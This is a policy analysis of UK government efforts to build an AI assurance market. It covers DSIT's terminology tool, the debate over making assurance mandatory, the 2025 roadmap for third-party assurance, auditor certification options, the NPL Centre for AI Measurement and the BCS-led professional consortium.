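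The public sector has its own self-assessment questionnaire. The Government Digital Service's *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) announced its release in December 2025, along with a new ethics framework, and promised more user testing and possibly an interactive version. Two months later, the government dropped its questionnaire for companies.

Spending on AI adoption has meanwhile grown. In June 2026 DSIT announced a £100 million fund, run through BridgeAI, for businesses to test British AI tools in their everyday operations. It also said a new consortium would write guidance on assurance. The grants could increase the number of AI systems to check, but DSIT does not say whether companies must have them independently assessed to receive the money.

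### The terminology tool

When DSIT announced the Terminology Tool for Responsible AI, it had already started developing the tool with NIST and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The work would begin with the UK and the US, and DSIT hoped the tool would eventually become a global reference.

The terminology tool could have cleared up confusion over words such as "bias". A buyer of recruitment software told DG Cities that any decision-making tool needs some bias, since it has to favour some candidates over others, and that the problem is "unwanted bias". In the AIME draft, DSIT made a similar distinction, treating bias as a statistical property and unfairness as its result in the real world. An employer and an auditor who use "bias" in different senses could agree on an audit and then disagree about what it found.

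There is no public record of the tool's release, although DSIT and its partners may have continued working on it. Similar projects show that the tool was feasible. NIST's *EU-US Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* reached a second edition after experts from the EU and US revised it in response to public comments. NIST has also released a glossary of trustworthy AI, but its *Glossary* page describes this as a beta spreadsheet, with a final release to follow.

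Even a finished terminology tool would have done little for trade by itself. An American customer could use it to look up what a British firm means by "AI assurance", but would still have to decide whether to trust the British audit. For that, the two countries would need common standards or an agreement to accept each other's assessments. The EU AI Act allows for such agreements, under which bodies in non-EU countries can assess high-risk AI systems for the European market.

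### Should companies have to buy assurance?

Four months before DSIT's report, the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, published a more forceful plan, *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024). It called for a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards on AI risk assessment, safety and security. It also called for DSIT to invest £50 million in "pull mechanisms", such as prizes and milestone payments, which reward companies only when they achieve a specified result. One example was a £10 million prize for ways to prove facts about a model without exposing private data. Such a method could show, for instance, that the model's training data contain no sensitive information.

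They argued that legal requirements would create demand for assurance, much as emissions standards led companies to invest in climate technology. A published timetable would also help assurance firms decide what to develop. Prizes would give these firms a reason to start developing it before there were enough customers.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways anticipated the objection that mandatory standards would slow innovation. They replied that standards need only be mandatory where the risks are significant, and that in those cases companies and public bodies will hesitate to use AI without assurance anyway. This is only partly convincing, because if customers refuse to use unchecked AI, developers already have a commercial reason to get it checked. A legal requirement is most useful when the harm falls on someone other than the customer, such as a job applicant whom the software unfairly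 rejects.

The briefing would not have solved that problem either. The standards it suggests are mostly for the most advanced AI models, and its example of a significant risk is AI in critical national infrastructure. A law like New York's on bias audits would be more likely to make the employer commission an audit. The briefing's economic case also relies on an estimate by Juniper Ventures that the global market for assurance technology will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would require it to more than double every year for seven years.

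One argument for a voluntary approach is that the standards are not yet settled. If the government made bias audits compulsory before there was agreement on how to do them, many companies would buy the cheapest one that met the requirement. Large firms could also afford compulsory audits more easily than small ones, a concern that respondents to the AIME consultation raised about procurement. Some evidence suggests that demand can grow without a new law. techUK reported in 2026 that investors were asking for evidence of assurance, insurers were taking it into account, and buyers were starting to write AI governance into contracts. However, techUK represents technology companies, and its account does not show how common these practices are.

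Finance may be a good place to try the voluntary approach. A Treasury plan published in July 2026 recommends a voluntary, industry-led scheme for third-party assurance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes financial services AI adoption plan* (2026). But banks and insurers already answer to powerful regulators, so success there would not show that a voluntary scheme can work in recruitment.

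Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways accepted that DSIT's standards for advanced AI were not ready to become law, and wanted to make them binding only once they were. They differed from DSIT mainly in wanting the government to commit to a timetable. Evidence of regulatory uncertainty gives their position some support. DSIT noted in June 2026 that nearly 60% of responses to a government review of technology adoption mentioned uncertainty about policy and regulation, because current rules were unclear and businesses expected them to change soon. A timetable would reduce that uncertainty, but so would a firm decision not to legislate.

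Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also wanted the government to apply assurance standards when it buys AI, a compromise that would not impose them on every company. Requiring independent checks of suppliers' answers would also have created paid work for assurance firms. When DSIT dropped AIME, it gave up its main plan for using government spending to create demand for assurance.

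## The roadmap for independent assurance and the work with the AI Safety Institute

DSIT aimed AIME and the platform at companies that might buy assurance. Its other two promises, a roadmap and joint work with AISI, concerned the suppliers. DSIT wanted more independent firms to check AI systems and buyers to be able to tell which firms were good.

### Why independent checks are scarce

Developers have an advantage as suppliers of assurance because they have access to their own models, but DSIT gave two reasons for not leaving the work to them. They may lack the legal, ethical or sociological expertise to spot some harms. They may also tolerate more risk than the system's users would, and so spend too little on checking it. A member of the public said in a focus group, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff."

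The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), the group of UK regulators, interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Providers found it hard to get access to clients' systems, especially when the client had bought its AI from another company. For example, the employer with the sifting software can invite an auditor in, but the software firm holds the model and the training data. To get round this, some providers second staff to the client or work on its systems remotely. Others make sure that the client's contract with the developer gives them access, which would help the employer only if it arranged this before signing.

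Independence also depends on who pays the auditor. DSIT treats an auditor as a third party if it is separate from both the developer and the user. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, uses a stricter definition, under which an auditor that has a contract with the company under review is second-party and only one without a contract is third-party. Many of the firms DSIT hopes to encourage would not count as third parties under this definition, since their clients pay them. An auditor that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient with a client, and DSIT did not propose to change who pays.

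### What the 38% figure measures

In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT said that not all assurance tools on the market reduce risk effectively. It cited its best-known evidence of poor quality, the World Privacy Forum's finding that more than 38% of AI governance tools involve problematic metrics.

The original study, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), did not examine that market. It sampled a limited set of tools from around the world, mainly ones that governments and multilateral organisations had published or promoted. Many were documents, such as practical guidance and self-assessment questionnaires, rather than products. The sample included NIST's risk management framework and scoring systems from the governments of Canada and Dubai. It contained 18 tools, according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, so "more than 38%" means seven of them.

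Kaye and Dixon counted a tool as problematic if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that academic research had criticised. A guide that mentions one of these measures therefore counts the same as software that relies on it. The study is a useful warning to governments that publish such tools, and a British auditor might well pick up a bad method from one. But Kaye and Dixon did not estimate how many assurance products sold in the UK are faulty.

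There is better evidence that buyers cannot judge quality. DSIT found that AI assurance certifications already existed, but that their quality was hard to establish. None was issued by an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. In a January 2026 paper for the Alan Turing Institute on defence, national security and policing, Karner and colleagues found that government organisations struggled to judge the quality of assurance companies and often adapted their own processes instead of hiring one.

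### Three routes to better quality

DSIT had promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 and published it on 3 September 2025, about eight months late. In it, DSIT compared three ways to help buyers recognise good assurance:

| Route | What a buyer would learn | Main benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | This auditor has the right skills | Gives workers a career path and firms a way to show competence | Needs agreed skills, training and qualifications |
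| Certify processes | This type of audit follows a set method | Makes services from different firms more consistent | Slow, costly and hard to update |
| Accredit firms | This firm is competent and impartial | Carries the authority of UKAS and may help exports | Few suitable standards exist |

Process certification would apply to a method such as a bias audit or a performance test. The British Standards Institution (BSI) already sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets, using an international standard on bias to keep its measurements consistent. A certificate could show customers that an auditor's method was repeatable. But auditors often combine several methods to suit the client, and customers could learn little about the whole job from a certificate for one of them. DSIT also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval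 takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off.

DSIT put professionals first because the other two routes depend more on technical standards, which were still developing. If experts disagree about how to do a bias audit, a certificate for one method may make it look as if they agree. DSIT also had a recent model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out the skills people in different cyber security jobs should have.

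The order is reasonable, but a profession also needs agreement on the skills its members should have. In a study for DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute found that all AI auditors needed to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector they worked in. Those who tested systems needed deeper technical knowledge, while those who examined a company's governance needed stronger leadership and strategy skills. Firms were training auditors themselves because suitable courses were expensive or of little practical use, and newcomers had no clear route into the field. DSIT accepted that it might be premature to set up a regulated profession, so it chose to work on the foundations first.

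Around the time of the roadmap, UKAS was already piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. Seven certification bodies were close to completing the pilot, and 12 more were in a second group. These bodies can certify that a company has a suitable management system, but certification does not show that the company's AI works. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the standard's criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

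DSIT left the certification of AI products out of the roadmap. This is an awkward gap because members of the public in its focus groups looked for kitemarks, which normally go on products. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already had to be certified before going on sale. A qualification for auditors would give the public nothing to look for when they use an AI system, unless companies advertise who checked it.

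### The four actions

DSIT made four commitments in the roadmap:

- It would bring together a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics in the first year. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps beginning with auditors.
- The consortium would help DSIT write a framework of the skills that different assurance jobs require.
- The consortium would also map the information that assurance providers need from their clients, as a basis for guidelines.
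- An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund would pay for new ways of checking highly capable AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

The map of information addresses the access problem most directly. DSIT listed what an auditor might need to see: the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and updates, and governance documents. Some audits require full access to a model's inner workings, while others require only the documents. Agreeing in advance on what the auditor will see would protect both sides, since companies worry about giving away trade secrets or exposing their systems to attack.

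Technical methods can reduce that worry. AISI, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without the developer handing it over. DSIT mentioned this work but committed only to the map and to exploring "levers" that might put the later guidelines into practice. Until it finds one, developers can refuse to follow the guidelines.

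### The innovation fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The first visible result of the fund was a research centre, the Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT signed a contract for it with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) on 21 January 2026, to run from April 2026 to March 2030. The contract is worth £10.5 million before VAT and £12.6 million with it, according to DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). DSIT awarded it without a competition, on the grounds that, for technical reasons, there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

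NPL maintains the UK's measurement standards, so that two laboratories that weigh the same object get the same answer. The centre will apply the same discipline to AI, where two auditors who test the same sifting software may get different answers because they choose different data or define bias differently. It is to develop testing tools, research good measures of performance, and help companies validate their own assurance products. Its targets in the notice are modest for the money, and NPL could meet them without any auditor using the results. They include at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total.

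NPL calls the centre "a cornerstone" of the £11 million innovation fund, but neither NPL nor DSIT seems to have said whether the fund is paying for it. If it is, this contract would leave about £0.5 million for everyone else, or nothing if the fund also covers the VAT.

The grant round seems to have missed its date. An entry in OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), which analysts updated on 28 July, still says the fund "will issue" £11 million, although they may have copied DSIT's wording. Stronger evidence comes from techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, which includes a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". techUK lists the centre separately, which suggests there is still money for grants. There appears to be no public record of an open call or any awards by December 2026.

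DSIT has also described the fund's purpose in two ways. The *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) describes it as supporting assurance of "highly capable" AI, while a statement to Parliament on the same day focuses on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The two could overlap, but an auditor with a better test for ordinary recruitment software might not qualify under the first description. That auditor would have fitted more easily into the earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended in March 2025 and awarded over £500,000 to four teams working on bias, one of them in HR and recruitment.

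### What happened to the work with AISI

Besides joint research by the RTA and AISI, DSIT promised in 2024 that the government would put more money into AISI's Systemic Safety Grants, which support research on protecting the society and infrastructure around AI as well as the models themselves. The government would also fund further work to stimulate the assurance market. DSIT would look at other ways to grow the UK's AI safety market, possibly including capital investment or new grants, and report publicly by spring 2025.

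DSIT mentioned neither the Systemic Safety Grants nor the public update in its 2025 roadmap. It may have reported on them elsewhere, so the omission is not evidence that it broke the promise. But the roadmap would have been a natural place for DSIT to tell assurance firms what it had done about the promise.

DSIT used the roadmap to distinguish AISI's work from its own. It wrote that AISI focused on security risks from advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, whereas assurance had to cover everyone who builds, sells or uses AI. The innovation fund was partly a response to this gap, although its emphasis on highly capable systems brings it closer to AISI's work.

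Some cooperation has continued. In June 2026 techUK wrote that NPL and AISI were leading the roadmap's work on innovation and measurement through the new centre. AISI tests advanced models with the cooperation of their developers, which gives it experience that few assurance firms have. If it shared its methods through the centre, smaller firms could learn from tests they lack the access to run themselves.

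The government has also opened a grant scheme that resembles what DSIT said it would explore. The *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* covers equipment, infrastructure and other capital costs, and assurance is one of its six focus areas. The scheme has no obvious link to the 2024 promise. Assurance firms would have to fit their proposals to a programme for building strategic assets, which does not pay for routine business.

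### The consortium

The consortium began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Computer Weekly reports that DSIT set it up and that BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, with the technologist Emma McGuigan as chair. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the other founding members as UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. techUK runs an advisory group for companies that sell or use assurance.

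These are sensible choices, but several members have an interest in the outcome. BCS had called for the registration of assurance professionals before DSIT adopted the idea, and says the roadmap reflects "long-standing recommendations" from its members. It could gain members and income from a new profession. BSI sells algorithm testing and will help shape rules that may apply to its competitors. Similarly, many of the people Groves and colleagues had interviewed thought their own organisation was best placed to run certification. The presence of the Ada Lovelace Institute should help, since it sells neither audits nor qualifications.

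In September 2026 techUK described the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information as "underway". The consortium does not appear to have published any of them by December. DSIT gave it a year, until June 2027, so it is not late. A certification scheme would come after that, so buyers are unlikely to be able to look for a certified auditor until at least three years after DSIT first promised to help them.

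### Is a profession the right place to start?

*Going pro?* came out two months before the roadmap and is the most detailed test of the idea. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked in auditing, model evaluation, standards or training. Nearly all liked the idea of some form of certification or accreditation, but they saw several ways it could fall short.

One concern about certifying auditors is that an employer that cannot tell a good audit from a bad one may be no better at judging qualifications. As one interviewee said of existing certificates, "Some just look nice, and some of them actually imply some capability." DSIT can fairly reply that several organisations now train and certify auditors to their own criteria, and that a single government-backed scheme would be easier to recognise. Such a scheme could also require trainers to be accredited.

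Another risk is that the best auditors will not seek certification. Auditors with strong reputations have little to gain from an exam, and if only newcomers take it, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. DSIT could reduce this risk by registering auditors based on their existing skills and experience. It raised this option in the roadmap but has not chosen between registration and certification.

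The rapid change in AI is harder to deal with. One evaluator told Groves and colleagues that the methods for testing AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. A qualification that covers current methods in detail could be out of date by the time people earn it, but one limited to general principles may not show that the holder can test AI systems. Groves and colleagues suggest separate modules for different skills and sectors, which auditors could add to over time. DSIT's idea of treating auditing as one specialism within a wider profession would allow this.

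Karner and colleagues give DSIT more support. They interviewed people from government and industry around the time DSIT published the roadmap, and they cite the lack of certification as one reason public bodies hesitate to buy assurance. They back DSIT's plan for a professional scheme, but want it to reflect the needs of each sector, either through a mix of representatives on the consortium or through separate consortiums. Auditors of hiring software and military drones may both need statistics, but a drone auditor also needs to understand combat conditions and hold a security clearance.

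Their research also points to obstacles that a certificate would not remove. Suppliers are reluctant to develop a service when a contract may end after the pilot. Some intelligence organisations already do most of their checks themselves, and some officials distrust outside suppliers on principle. Police forces, however, have used outside testers without waiting for a profession to form. They had the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) test the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and NPL subcontracted a private company. In that case the police could rely on NPL's reputation.

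The interviewees in *Going pro?* thought that regulation and commercial pressure would do most to create a profession. One wanted annual audits to be compulsory from 2027, to leave time to train enough auditors. Another warned that under strict rules the largest accountancy and consulting firms could end up with the market, and said this had largely happened under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms. Compulsory audits would bring in work, but small specialist firms, which DSIT particularly wants to help, might not get much of it.

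DSIT's sequence avoids that danger, but it asks people to invest in a qualification before they know whether clients will pay for it. The auditor's access also still depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. If the software firm refuses to give access to its model, a certified auditor can tell the employer little more than an uncertified one could. A good code of ethics might at least require the auditor to disclose this limitation in the report, and to decline the job when there would be too little evidence to support a conclusion.
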